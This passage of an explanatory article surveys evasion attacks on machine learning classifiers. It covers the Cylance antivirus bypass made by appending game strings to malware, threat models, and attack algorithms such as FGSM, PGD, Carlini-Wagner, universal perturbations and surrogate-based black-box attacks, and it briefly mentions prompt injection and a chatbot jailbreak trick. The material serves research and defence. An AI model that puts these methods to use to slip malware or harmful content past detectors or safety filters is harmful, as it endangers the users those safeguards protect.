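# Evasion attacks on machine learning models: how inputs are crafted to be misclassified, and why they are hard to anticipate

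## What is an evasion attack?

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the input to a machine learning model already in use so that the model gives a wrong output, without altering the model or its training data. Researchers call an input made for this purpose an adversarial example. They have demonstrated evasion attacks on spam filters, malware detectors, face recognition, speech transcription and road-sign recognition.

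*Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019), by the security firm Skylight Cyber, describes an example of an attack on Cylance's antivirus product, which used a neural network to classify Windows programs as malicious or benign. The researchers began with Mimikatz, a well-known tool for stealing passwords. Cylance's engine gave their copy a score of −852 on a scale from −1000 for the most malicious files to +1000 for the most harmless. They then copied the text strings from the main program file of a video game, Rocket League, to the end of the Mimikatz file. The score rose to 999. The program's own code was unchanged, and it still ran on a machine with Cylance installed.

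The trick worked because the engine reduced each program to 7,000 numbers, called features, and computed the score from those numbers alone. Many of the features depended on which strings the file contained, and strings are easy to add. Cylance also kept a short list of exceptions for software that the main model had presumably misjudged. The game was on that list, so the researchers guessed that the model might be biased towards anything resembling it. They added the strings several times over to 384 malicious files from online collections, and 88.54% passed as benign. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public vulnerability notice, gives a success rate of about 85%, compared with 50% in Cylance's internal tests. Cylance shipped a patch within three days of learning of the problem, but the centre's analysts did not expect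 an easy solution, because they saw the flaw as an instance of a weakness common to machine learning algorithms.

### Scores, boundaries and gradients

Cylance's product was a classifier, a function that takes an input and returns one of a fixed set of classes. Many classifiers compute a score and compare it with a threshold. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) describes the simplest kind, the linear classifier, which was common in spam filters. Each feature xᵢ (say, whether a certain word occurs in the email) has a weight wᵢ. The filter adds up the weights of the features present and marks the email as spam if the total w·x exceeds a threshold T. The gap, |w·x − T|, is how much weight someone would have to add or remove to change the answer.

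Suppose "winner" has weight 2, "refund" has weight 3, and the threshold is 2. An email with both words scores 5, so its gap above the threshold is 3. "Meeting" has weight −1.5 and "agenda" has weight −2, because those words appeared mostly in legitimate mail in the training data. A spammer who adds both words lowers the score to 1.5, which is below the threshold, so the email goes through with its sales pitch unchanged.

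The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which a model's answer switches from one class to another. It is flat for a linear classifier, but for a neural network it is a complicated surface in a space with as many dimensions as the input has values, and an attacker can't find a way across it just by reading the weights. The attacker can instead calculate one with the mathematics used in training. A training algorithm computes a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's output is on an example with a known label, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. The same mathematics can be applied to the input to compute a gradient, which lists the rate at which the loss changes as each input value changes, such as the brightness of a pixel. An attacker with a copy of the model can compute this gradient and learn which small changes to the input would increase the loss most.

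### The assumption that an attacker breaks

Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy on test examples that were not used in training. That accuracy indicates future performance only if future inputs come from the same distribution as the test examples, so that each kind of input is as likely in use as in the test. The standard form of this assumption is that examples are independent and identically distributed.

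Goodfellow (2018) points out in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that an attacker violates both parts of the assumption that inputs are independent and identically distributed. The inputs are no longer identically distributed, because the attacker can pick unusual ones that the training data hardly covered. They are also no longer independent, because an attacker who finds one mistake can send the same input repeatedly. A spam filter that misclassifies only one email in a thousand will therefore perform badly if every spammer sends that email.

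*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) criticizes learning algorithms for assuming that the process generating the data is independent of what the person building the classifier does. Spammers change their emails in response to the filter. Methods for "concept drift", which let a model follow data that changes over time, do not solve this because they do not account for changes that depend on the classifier itself. The Rocket League strings are a fairly good example. In the files that Cylance trained on, such strings were probably decent evidence that a program was harmless, but they stopped being evidence once outsiders learned that the model relied on them.

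### What counts as evasion and what does not

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard vocabulary for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It places evasion at the deployment stage, after training. Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker corrupts the training data or the model's parameters so that the model learns the wrong thing. A backdoor attack is a hybrid of the two. The attacker plants a pattern during training, such as a small white square in the corner of some pictures, and later puts the same pattern into an input to trigger the error. This requires control over both stages, whereas in evasion the model is the one its developer meant to build.

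The NIST taxonomy excludes ordinary inaccuracy. An evasion attack differs from an ordinary error in its intent, so the same input can be either. Goodfellow photographed an apple in a mesh bag, and a leading vision model tagged it only as "material". He counts the picture as an adversarial example because he was looking for a strange setting that would fool the model. If a shopper had taken it just to get a picture of an apple, the mistake would have been an ordinary error. Under his definition, the attacker does not have to start with a clean image and alter it slightly, and the attack does not have to succeed. The NIST glossary is narrower and requires a modified input that causes an error. Goodfellow does not require success because, if he did, the error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition and nobody could use it to compare defences.

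Prompt attacks on generative models are a separate branch in the NIST taxonomy. In prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into text that a language model will read, such as a web page, and the model follows them. Vassilev and colleagues attribute much of this vulnerability to language models receiving instructions and data through the same channel, a problem that malware classifiers do not have. In *Securing AI Systems*, written at Japan's AI Safety Institute, Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025) object that the NIST scheme is repetitive (model poisoning alone has three identifiers) and re-sort the attacks by technique, but they also keep evasion and prompt injection separate. The separation in the NIST taxonomy is not complete, since its chapter on evasion includes a trick in which a user draws a forbidden word in text characters to get a harmful answer from a chatbot.

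### The threat model

A threat model is a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. A claim that a machine learning model is secure means little without one. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history and survey of the field, gives a detailed template for threat models.

Take the goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model returns any wrong class, while a targeted attack needs one particular wrong class. Goodfellow's illustration is a face recognition system at the door of a secure building. An intruder gains nothing if the system merely gets their name wrong; it has to take them for a specific person who has access. With a malware detector the distinction disappears, because there is only one wrong answer to aim for. (Biggio and Roli use "targeted" differently, for attacks on particular samples or users, so the word needs checking from paper to paper.)

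Attackers differ in how much they know about the target model. Biggio and Roli list four things an attacker might know: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. A white-box attacker knows all four. A grey-box attacker knows some, typically the features and the type of algorithm, and can collect similar data to train a surrogate, a stand-in for the target model. A black-box attacker can at most send inputs and see outputs. White-box attackers may be rare in practice, but Vassilev and colleagues justify studying them as a test against the worst case. Biggio and Roli doubt that anybody attacks with no knowledge, because an attacker needs some idea of what a detector examines to choose a sensible change. For example, adding dead code (code that never executes) to a virus will achieve nothing against a detector that monitors what programs do when they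 run.

The Cylance case falls somewhere between grey-box and white-box. The researchers extracted the model from the product and could score any file they liked, but they never had the training data. After they published the strings, people who knew nothing about neural networks could use them. Anyone writing a threat model has to decide whether it covers the person who discovers an attack or the much larger number of people who copy it.

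The difficulty of defense also depends on who commits first. If the attacker does, the defender can train on the attack and, according to Goodfellow, usually wins. Defense becomes extremely difficult when the defender commits first, as a company does when it ships a product to its customers, and the attacker can study the result.

### Why the permitted change is usually small

The last part of the threat model is capability, meaning what the attacker may do to the input. In research on images, this is nearly always a perturbation budget. The attacker starts from a clean image x and may submit x + δ, where the perturbation δ has a size of at most ε (epsilon). A norm measures this size. L0 counts the values changed, L2 is the Euclidean length of the change, and L-infinity is the largest change to any single value. If an image has 784 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, and the attacker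 shifts every pixel by 0.1, the perturbation measures 784 in L0, 2.8 in L2 and 0.1 in L-infinity.

Researchers keep the budget, ε, small so that they can score the model's answers. To say that a model got an altered image wrong, a researcher must know the right answer, and asking people to label every altered image is slow and expensive. If the altered image is close enough to one with a known label, the researcher can reuse that label. Ideally, ε would be as large as possible without changing what the picture shows. Goodfellow calls it a common misconception that the budget is small so that people will not notice the change.

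The same reasoning guides the choice of norm. Goodfellow measured distances between handwritten digits. Random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel leaves a 4 recognisable as a 4, yet in L2 that noise has length 4.8, while the closest pair of different digits he lists, a 4 and a 9, are only 2.83 apart. An L2 budget large enough to allow the noise would also let an attacker turn that 4 into a real 9, and a model that answered "9" would be correct. In L-infinity the noise is the smaller change, as it should be, at 0.3 compared with 0.76 for the closest pair of different digits.

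Limiting attacks to small changes is a sensible convention, but real attackers have no reason to follow it. Goodfellow himself describes the norm-bounded setting as a toy game, useful for basic research because it is clear and because defenders had found it so hard to win. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) treats imperceptibility as an assumption about the attacker and considers other rules, including one that allows any change to an input that preserves its content. The Cylance researchers first appended about 5 megabytes of strings to a program, later trimmed to 60 kilobytes. Both additions exceeded any norm limit in the image literature, but this didn't matter because nobody was going to inspect the file by eye. Their constraint was that the program still had to run. Dalvi and colleagues had assigned a cost to every change to an email, with the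 spammer stopping when the changes cost more than getting through the filter was worth.

### From spam filters to neural networks

Biggio and Roli date the field to 2004 and work on spam filters, and complain that many papers date it to 2014, when work on image recognition made it famous. Vassilev and colleagues trace it back further, to a theoretical paper of 1988. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues treated filtering as a game in which a spammer with full knowledge of the filter computes the least burdensome changes that get an email through, and the filter's designer then anticipates those changes. A year later Lowd and Meek dropped the assumption of full knowledge as unrealistic and let the attacker learn by sending test messages. They proved that, against a linear filter with continuous features, a manageable number of queries (polynomial in the size of the problem) is enough to find an evading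 message almost as good for the attacker as the best one possible. In 2013 two groups, one led by Battista Biggio and the other by Christian Szegedy, independently used gradients to compute adversarial examples, and Szegedy's group fooled deep neural networks with changes too small to see. Goodfellow, who worked on the Szegedy paper and coined the term "adversarial example" for it, says the wider field took notice only then because, until about 2013, image classifiers made so many mistakes on ordinary pictures that another mistake interested nobody.

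## How does an attacker compute an input that the model gets wrong?

An attacker with a full copy of the model can search for an adversarial example by optimization, much as in training, except that the weights stay fixed and the input changes to raise the loss. Training and the attack both use backpropagation, which computes gradients by working backwards through the network's layers, so ordinary training software already contains most of what the attacker needs.

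The attacker wants a large error and a small perturbation, but usually has to trade one for the other. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of attack algorithms, divides them into two families by how they handle this trade-off. Fixed-budget attacks look for the worst error they can cause with a perturbation no larger than a given ε. Minimum-norm attacks, which include the first well-known attack on deep networks, look for the smallest perturbation that causes any error.

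### The smallest perturbation

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, start with an image x, whose pixel values run from 0 to 1, and pick a wrong label l. If f is the classifier and r is the perturbation, the problem is:

minimize ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and every value of x + r lying between 0 and 1.

The condition on the pixel values ensures that the result is still a valid image. The condition on the label is the hard part. A label jumps from one class to another with nothing in between, so its gradient gives an optimizer no direction to follow. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced that condition with a loss, which falls smoothly as the model comes closer to answering l:

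minimize c·‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l), again with every value between 0 and 1.

The constant c sets how much weight the size of the perturbation gets relative to the loss. If c is too high, the best solution leaves the image almost unchanged, and the label doesn't change. If c is too low, the label changes but the perturbation is bigger than necessary. They solved the problem repeatedly for different values of c, looking for the closest image that the model would label l. The solver was box-constrained L-BFGS, an old general-purpose algorithm that estimates a function's curvature from successive gradients and can keep each variable within a range. This would give the exact answer if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped, so that any local minimum is also the global minimum). A neural network's loss isn't convex, so the answer is approximate and a closer adversarial example may exist.

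The approximation was good enough for Szegedy and colleagues to find an adversarial example for every sample they tried on every network they studied. Each example was hard to tell from the original by eye. The networks included small classifiers for MNIST (a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits) and AlexNet, then a leading network for recognizing objects in photographs. The researchers made AlexNet label varied, randomly chosen pictures as "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

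Among the MNIST models, a linear classifier trained with an extreme penalty on large weights required the largest distortion. It took 0.14 per pixel on average to bring its accuracy to zero, compared with about 0.06 for the small neural networks. But it also got 20% of the clean test digits wrong, while those networks got under 2% wrong.

### One step along the gradient

Running an optimizer many times for each image is slow. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed the fast gradient sign method, which needs only one gradient and can be derived in a few lines.

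Let J(x) be the loss on the correct label and g its gradient at x. For a small perturbation η, the loss is approximately linear:

J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₙηₙ.

Under an L-infinity budget, each ηᵢ can be anything from −ε to ε regardless of what the others are. So the attacker can maximize each term separately. The term gᵢηᵢ is largest when ηᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and the full size ε, which gives

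η = ε · sign(g).

Every pixel moves by ε, up or down. A pixel with a tiny gradient moves as far as one with a huge gradient, because an L-infinity budget charges nothing for moving additional pixels. (Under an L2 budget, which does charge for them, the best step is proportional to the gradient itself.)

Logistic regression, a linear classifier that converts its score s into a probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), shows how much such a step can do. Suppose the classifier has 100 inputs, each with a weight of 0.5 or −0.5, and gives an example a score of 2, which means a probability of 0.88 for the correct class. The loss gradient is about −0.06 for each input with a positive weight and 0.06 for each input with a negative weight. With ε = 0.05, the attacker lowers each input with a positive weight by 0.05 and raises each of the others by 0.05. Each change lowers the score by only 0.025, but the 100 changes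 together lower it by 2.5, to −0.5. The probability of the correct class is now 0.38, so the classifier gives the wrong answer.

With ten inputs instead of 100, the same ε would have lowered the score by only 0.25. In general, the score changes by ε times the average size of a weight times the number of inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues based their explanation of why adversarial examples exist on this relationship.

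For logistic regression the method is exact, so no other perturbation within the budget raises the loss more. The linear approximation of the loss can still be poor. In the example, it predicts a rise from 0.13 to 0.42, but the loss actually rises to 0.97. This error doesn't affect the choice of η, which depends only on the direction of the effect, and the approximation gets that right.

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. With ε = 0.25, the attack raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. A maxout network, a strong type of neural network at the time, misclassified 89.4% of digits altered with the same ε, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A change of a quarter of the brightness range is easy to see, but people can still read the digits because nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or no ink. On photographs, the attack changed the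 answer of GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, with an ε of 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest difference an 8-bit image can store. These results are from 2014, on models with no defences.

### Many small steps

A neural network's gradient changes from place to place, so the best direction at the original image may be a bad one by the time the attacker has moved by ε. This matters most when the attacker wants a specific wrong class. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) compared attacks on Inception v3, which sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. A single gradient-sign step could always cause some misclassification if ε was large enough, but it reached a randomly chosen target class on 2% of images, whereas many small steps did so on 99%.

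The method of many small steps comes from Alexey Kurakin and colleagues. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a software package of attacks, lists it as the basic iterative method. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied a version with random starting points under the name projected gradient descent, or PGD. ("Descent" is confusing here, since the attacker is climbing. It refers to going down on the negative of the loss.) For an L-infinity budget, it works like this:

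1. Pick a random point within the budget around the original image x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every value by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Project the result back into the budget. Any value that is now more than ε from its original goes back to the nearest permitted value, and any value below 0 or above 1 goes back to 0 or 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.
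6. Start again from another random point, as often as time allows, and keep the most damaging result.

If a pixel's original brightness is 0.50 and the budget is 0.03, its brightness can't exceed 0.53. Another upward step of 0.01 from there would take it to 0.54, so the projection returns it to 0.53. If changes to other pixels later reverse the sign of the gradient at this pixel, the next step lowers its brightness to 0.52. PGD can therefore correct its early moves, unlike the single-step method. With an L2 budget, the projection shrinks the whole perturbation to length ε without changing its direction.

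Mądry and colleagues measured how much an attacker gains from extra effort against an MNIST network they had trained on adversarial examples to make it resistant. A single step reduced an ordinary network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%, so a stronger attack could reduce it only a little further. They allowed changes of up to 0.3 and used steps of 0.01 in training.

| Attack on the resistant MNIST network | Steps | Starting points | Accuracy left |
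|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 98.8% |
| Fast gradient sign | 1 | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD | 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| PGD | 100 | 20 | 89.3% |

On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, their resistant network was 56.1% accurate against the fast one-step attack and 45.8% against a twenty-step attack. Testing it only with the one-step attack would have overestimated its accuracy under attack by about ten percentage points.

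No finite number of restarts can prove that the attacker has found the worst input, but Mądry and colleagues argued that PGD comes close to finding it. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, although the end points were far apart. They therefore conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much better maxima, though they acknowledged that isolated ones could exist.

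Later tests suggest that restarts help more than this implies. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports a resistant CIFAR-10 model whose accuracy fell only from 57.4% to 57.2% when the attack was extended to 100 steps. An outside researcher, Marius Mosbach, then ran 100 steps with 1,000 restarts on 1,000 of the test images and reduced accuracy to 52.9%. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that three random starts also raised attack success rates on newer image models across four datasets, though they didn't change which models were more vulnerable. The two sets of findings are compatible because, when an image is already close to being misclassified, a run that reaches a slightly higher loss than the others can be enough to change the model's prediction.

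The step size is another weak point. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, point out that PGD with a fixed step tends to stall after a few iterations, so running many iterations does not guarantee a strong attack. Their replacement, Auto-PGD, starts with a step of 2ε to explore the permitted region. At intervals, it checks whether fewer than three quarters of the recent steps have raised the loss or the best loss has stopped improving. If either is true, it halves the step and resumes from the best point found so far.

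They compared the methods on 43 models trained to resist L-infinity attacks. With the usual loss, the best fixed-step version of PGD reduced average accuracy to 54.84%, and Auto-PGD reduced it to 54.00%. Keeping the fixed step but changing the loss to one designed by Carlini and Wagner helped the attacker more, reducing average accuracy to 50.42%.

### The Carlini-Wagner attack

The usual loss is cross-entropy. A network's last layer produces a raw score, or logit, for each class. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum, and cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. This loss goes flat when the model is confident, which makes it difficult for an attacker to use. In the two-class case, the gradient contains a factor equal to the probability of the wrong class. If the correct class's score is higher by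 2, that factor is 0.12. If it is higher by 20, the factor is about two billionths, and once the gap is somewhat above 100, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the factor to zero. An attack based on the sign of the gradient then has no direction to follow, even if the decision boundary is close.

Carlini and Wagner avoid the problem by working with the raw scores. Let Zᵢ(x′) be the score for class i on the altered image x′, and let t be the class the attacker wants. Their loss is

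f(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ ).

Suppose a model scores a picture of a cat 8 for "cat", 5 for "dog" and 3 for "truck", and the attacker wants it classified as "truck". The loss is the highest score among the other classes minus the score for "truck", or 8 − 3 = 5, so it reaches 0 when "truck" ties with the strongest other class. The parameter κ (kappa) sets how large a lead the attack aims for. With κ = 0, the loss stops falling at the tie, while with κ = 10 it keeps falling until "truck" leads by 10. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of the field, notes that an example made with κ = 0 is fragile, because another slight change may bring back the right answer.

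The L2 version of the full attack is

minimize ‖δ‖₂² + c·f(x + δ).

The constant c now multiplies the loss, whereas Szegedy and colleagues applied it to the size of the perturbation, so a larger c now gives more weight to causing a misclassification. In the logistic regression example above, the score was 2, and the most efficient change, spread evenly over all 100 inputs, lowers it by 5 for each unit of L2 length. For a perturbation of length d, the attacker therefore minimizes d² + c·(2 − 5d) as long as the score is above zero. With c = 0.1, the minimum is at d = 0.25. The score is still 0.75 there, so the attack fails, because a larger perturbation would increase d² by more than it reduced the loss term. With c = 0.16, the minimum is at d = 0.4, exactly on the decision boundary, and each input has changed by 0.04.

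In this linear case, raising c beyond 0.16 makes no difference. In a neural network, setting c too high worsens the result, because the first steps reduce the loss as fast as possible regardless of the size of the perturbation. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and that above 1 it always succeeded but found worse solutions. They therefore use binary search to find the smallest c that works, raising c when the optimizer fails and lowering it when it succeeds. In their experiments this took 20 rounds of up to 10,000 gradient steps each. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the manual for another software library, describes the same search.

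The attack must keep each pixel between 0 and 1. Clipping pixels after each step interferes with optimizers that carry momentum from one step to the next. Carlini and Wagner instead write each pixel of the altered image as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 whatever w is, and optimize over w. Image files store brightness as whole numbers, so the attack rounds its result at the end. If the model no longer misclassifies the rounded image, a short search that changes one pixel value at a time restores the error.

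The loss made a bigger difference than the handling of the pixel range. Carlini and Wagner tried seven losses on MNIST with random target classes. Three of those based on softmax probabilities succeeded on only 44% to 74% of the images, depending on the method used to enforce the range. Cross-entropy always succeeded, but its average L2 perturbation was 4.35, compared with 3.47 for the loss on raw scores. They attributed these worse results to the constant c. Between an image and its adversarial counterpart, the raw score of the target class changes almost linearly, so a single value of c can balance perturbation size against loss along the whole path. For a loss based on probabilities, the average gradient they measured was about a millionth near the original image and about a half near the boundary. A value of c large enough to move the attack away from the original image is therefore about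 a million times too large near the boundary.

*Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) found the same effect on two small CIFAR-10 networks. The attack succeeded on every image when its loss was computed from raw scores. When the loss used probabilities or cross-entropy, success fell to 88.62% on one network and 93.41% on the other. A defender who ran only the weaker version would have overestimated the networks' robustness.

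Carlini and Wagner also built L0 and L-infinity versions of their L2 attack. The L0 attack runs the L2 attack, finds the pixel whose change contributed least, freezes it at its original value, and repeats until the L2 attack fails with the remaining pixels. The L-infinity attack penalizes only changes above a threshold, and lowers the threshold by a tenth each time it succeeds. All three attacks found an adversarial example for every image tested. The L0 and L2 perturbations were between two and ten times smaller than those of the best earlier attacks. On ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner could get any label they wanted by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel. The attacks were often 10 to 100 times slower than previous ones, but none took more than a few minutes per image, which is fast enough for an attacker who needs only one.

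### Smallest change or highest confidence?

An attacker who can make a larger change without bad consequences has little reason to stop at the decision boundary. In the logistic regression example, a change of 0.04 per input produces only a tie. A change of 0.1 per input can lower the score to −3, at which point the classifier gives the wrong class a probability of 0.95.

Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed, and they trace it to the history of the subject. Szegedy's group was trying to find out what neural networks had learned. They looked for the smallest change that would turn one class into another, expecting to see a new background or a different shape, and were surprised to see almost nothing. Biggio's group came from spam and malware detection. They fixed a maximum amount of change and, within it, maximized the model's confidence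 in the wrong answer:

maximize (highest score of any wrong class − score of the correct class) subject to d(x, x′) ≤ d_max,

where d is the distance between the original and the altered input.

Their work was partly a response to a mistaken result. In 2013, Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov tested a detector of malicious PDF files that used a nonlinear classifier, and their most aggressive evasion strategy succeeded on only 0.025% of the malicious files. They suspected that the classifier's nonlinear transformation was too hard to invert. Biggio and Roli thought the attack suited linear classifiers but was too simple for a nonlinear one. An attacker doesn't need to invert the transformation, because the gradient gives the direction in which the score changes fastest. Šrndić and Laskov later used the gradient attack themselves and showed that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable.

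Biggio and Roli recommend that defenders plot accuracy against the permitted amount of change to the input, and they call the result a security evaluation curve. Their example is the vision system of iCub, a humanoid robot that had learned to recognize 28 kinds of objects. One version rejected inputs too far from anything in its training data, which helped against small perturbations. With larger ones, the network's internal representation of an altered detergent bottle became indistinguishable from that of a cup, and the rejection rule stopped working. Testing only one small perturbation size would have missed this failure.

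Smallest-change attacks can also produce such a curve. If the tester records the smallest successful perturbation for each image, the accuracy left at any budget ε is the share of images that the model originally classified correctly and that need a perturbation larger than ε to be misclassified. Cinà and colleagues use this to compare both families of attacks on one scale. They tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, all with the same limit on how often an attack could run the model or compute a gradient. Very few consistently outperformed the others. Different implementations of the same attack gave noticeably different results, and the testers found five programming errors in the code of some attacks. Many implementations also returned the last input they had tried, which isn't always the best one. The smallest distance an attack finds is therefore only an upper limit on the true smallest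 distance, and an attack may fail because of its code.

### One perturbation for many images

All of these methods compute a new perturbation for each input. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a single perturbation v that changes a classifier's answer on most images. The optimization is then done only once, and anyone who has v can attack a new image by adding v to it, without access to the model.

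Their algorithm starts with v = 0 and goes through a collection of images. If adding v to an image already changes its label, the algorithm moves on. Otherwise it computes the smallest additional change that takes the image plus v across the decision boundary, adds that change to v and projects v back within the size limit. It makes several passes, until v changes the labels of a large enough share of the collection. It computes each change with DeepFool, an earlier attack that treats the network as linear around the current point, calculates the shortest path to the boundary of that simplified model, moves there and repeats.

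"Universal Adversarial Perturbations" computed a single perturbation for each of six ImageNet classifiers, using 10,000 training images and changing pixel values by at most 10 on the 0–255 scale. When added to 50,000 new images, the perturbations changed between 77.8% and 93.7% of the labels, depending on the network, counting any change whether or not the original label was right. A perturbation computed from only 500 images, fewer than one for each of the 1,000 classes, still changed more than 30% of labels on GoogLeNet. Shuffling the training images produced a different perturbation each time, so a defender can't just look for one known pattern.

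The networks mostly assigned the altered images to a few "dominant" classes, although the algorithm didn't specify a target. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspect that these classes occupy large regions of the space of possible images. The perturbations also worked to some extent on other networks. The one computed for a network called VGG-19 changed between 53.6% and 73.5% of the labels on the other five networks.

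## How do attacks work when the model is hidden or the input must still do its job?

A perturbation computed on one model often fools others, as the one for VGG-19 did. Researchers call this effect transfer. It lets an attacker who doesn't know a model's weights make an adversarial example on a different model and try it on the target. The attacker can also send inputs to the target and learn from its answers.

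### Attacking a surrogate

Szegedy and colleagues measured transfer by making adversarial versions of MNIST digits for one model and testing them on other models. The rows below show the model they attacked, and the columns show the model that classified the results. The two linear classifiers differ in how heavily training penalized large weights, and the neural networks differ in the size of their two hidden layers.

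| Examples made for | Perturbation per pixel | Error: linear, light penalty | Error: linear, heavy penalty | Error: network 100-100 | Error: network 200-200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered digits) | 0 | 6.7% | 21.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Linear, light penalty | 0.062 | 100% | 22.7% | 2% | 3.9% |
| Linear, heavy penalty | 0.14 | 71.9% | 100% | 48.1% | 47% |
| Network 100-100 | 0.058 | 28.9% | 21.1% | 100% | 6.6% |
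| Network 200-200 | 0.065 | 38.2% | 23.8% | 20.3% | 100% |

Not all of these error rates reflect transfer. The heavily penalized linear classifier got 21.2% of unaltered digits wrong, so its 22.7% error rate on another model's examples shows almost no transfer. The neural networks made no errors on unaltered digits or on digits with random noise of 0.1 per pixel, so one network's 20.3% error rate on examples made for the other does reflect transfer. The 47% and 48% rates do too, but those perturbations were more than twice as large.

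Adversarial examples transfer to other models much more often when the perturbations are larger. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves, trained networks A and B on one half and network C on the other, and made adversarial examples for A. These fooled B 26.2% of the time and C 5.9% of the time, compared with an ordinary error rate of about 2%. Enlarging the same perturbations from about 0.06 to 0.1 per pixel raised the rates to 98% for B and 43% for C. An example that only just crosses one model's decision boundary may not cross another's, so an attacker who relies on transfer has reason to use as much of the perturbation budget as possible.

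To train a surrogate, an attacker normally needs labelled data similar to the target's. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, got the labels from the target itself. Their attacker sees only the label that the target returns for each input, and has to choose inputs that reveal as much as possible. Random noise didn't work, probably because it looks nothing like real inputs. They used this procedure instead:

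1. Collect a few realistic inputs, such as ten handwritten examples of each digit.
2. Ask the target to label them, and train a surrogate on the answers.
3. For each input x, compute the gradient of the surrogate's output for the label that the target gave, and create a new input x + λ·sign(gradient), where λ is a small step.
4. Add the new inputs to the collection, which doubles its size, and return to step 2.

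The new inputs lie in the directions in which the surrogate's output changes fastest, so the target's labels for them help locate the target's decision boundary. After a few rounds, the attacker runs an ordinary gradient attack on the surrogate and sends the resulting inputs to the target.

Papernot and colleagues tested this on MetaMind, a company whose online service trained classifiers automatically. They uploaded 50,000 MNIST images and 36 hours later had access to a classifier that was 94.97% accurate and whose design they didn't know. They then drew 100 digits with a laptop trackpad, expanded these to 6,400 labelled inputs over six rounds, and trained a surrogate that classified only 67% of the MNIST test digits correctly. Even so, MetaMind's classifier misclassified 78.72% of the digits they altered using this surrogate and gradient-sign perturbations with ε = 0.3. When they started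 with 150 MNIST test images instead, the surrogate was 81.2% accurate and the misclassification rate rose to 84.24%.

The surrogate needs to roughly match the target's decision boundary, but its own accuracy seems to matter less. In a second experiment with German road signs, examples from a surrogate with 60% accuracy transferred about as well as those from surrogates with 71%. Papernot and colleagues concluded that the surrogate's architecture also has a limited effect. Their figures make this a bit doubtful, since transfer rates across nine architectures ranged from 43% to 76%, and the highest rate came from a surrogate with the same architecture as the target.

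*Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that adversarial examples also transfer between different kinds of model, including neural networks, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers. With labels for only 800 inputs, its attack made a classifier hosted by Amazon misclassify 96.19% of adversarial examples and one hosted by Google 88.94%. The results show that keeping a model's weights secret can do little to protect it. They don't show that the companies' own products were equally easy to fool, because the researchers created both classifiers for the experiment.

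### Learning from the target's answers

Transfer is much less reliable when the attacker wants a particular wrong answer. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) therefore estimated the target model's gradient from the probabilities it returned, without a surrogate.

The obvious way to estimate a gradient is to change one pixel value at a time and see how the probability changes. Their target, Inception v3, takes images with nearly 270,000 values, so a single gradient would cost at least that many queries. Ilyas and colleagues instead changed all the values at once with random noise:

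gradient ≈ 1/(2nσ) · Σ [P(x + σuᵢ) − P(x − σuᵢ)]·uᵢ.

Here P is the probability of the class the attacker wants, each of the n patterns uᵢ is random noise, and σ sets the strength of the noise. If adding a pattern to the image raises P to 0.12 and subtracting it lowers P to 0.09, the pattern's weight in the sum is the difference, 0.03. The weighted sum points roughly in the direction of the true gradient, so the attacker can use it in PGD in place of that gradient.

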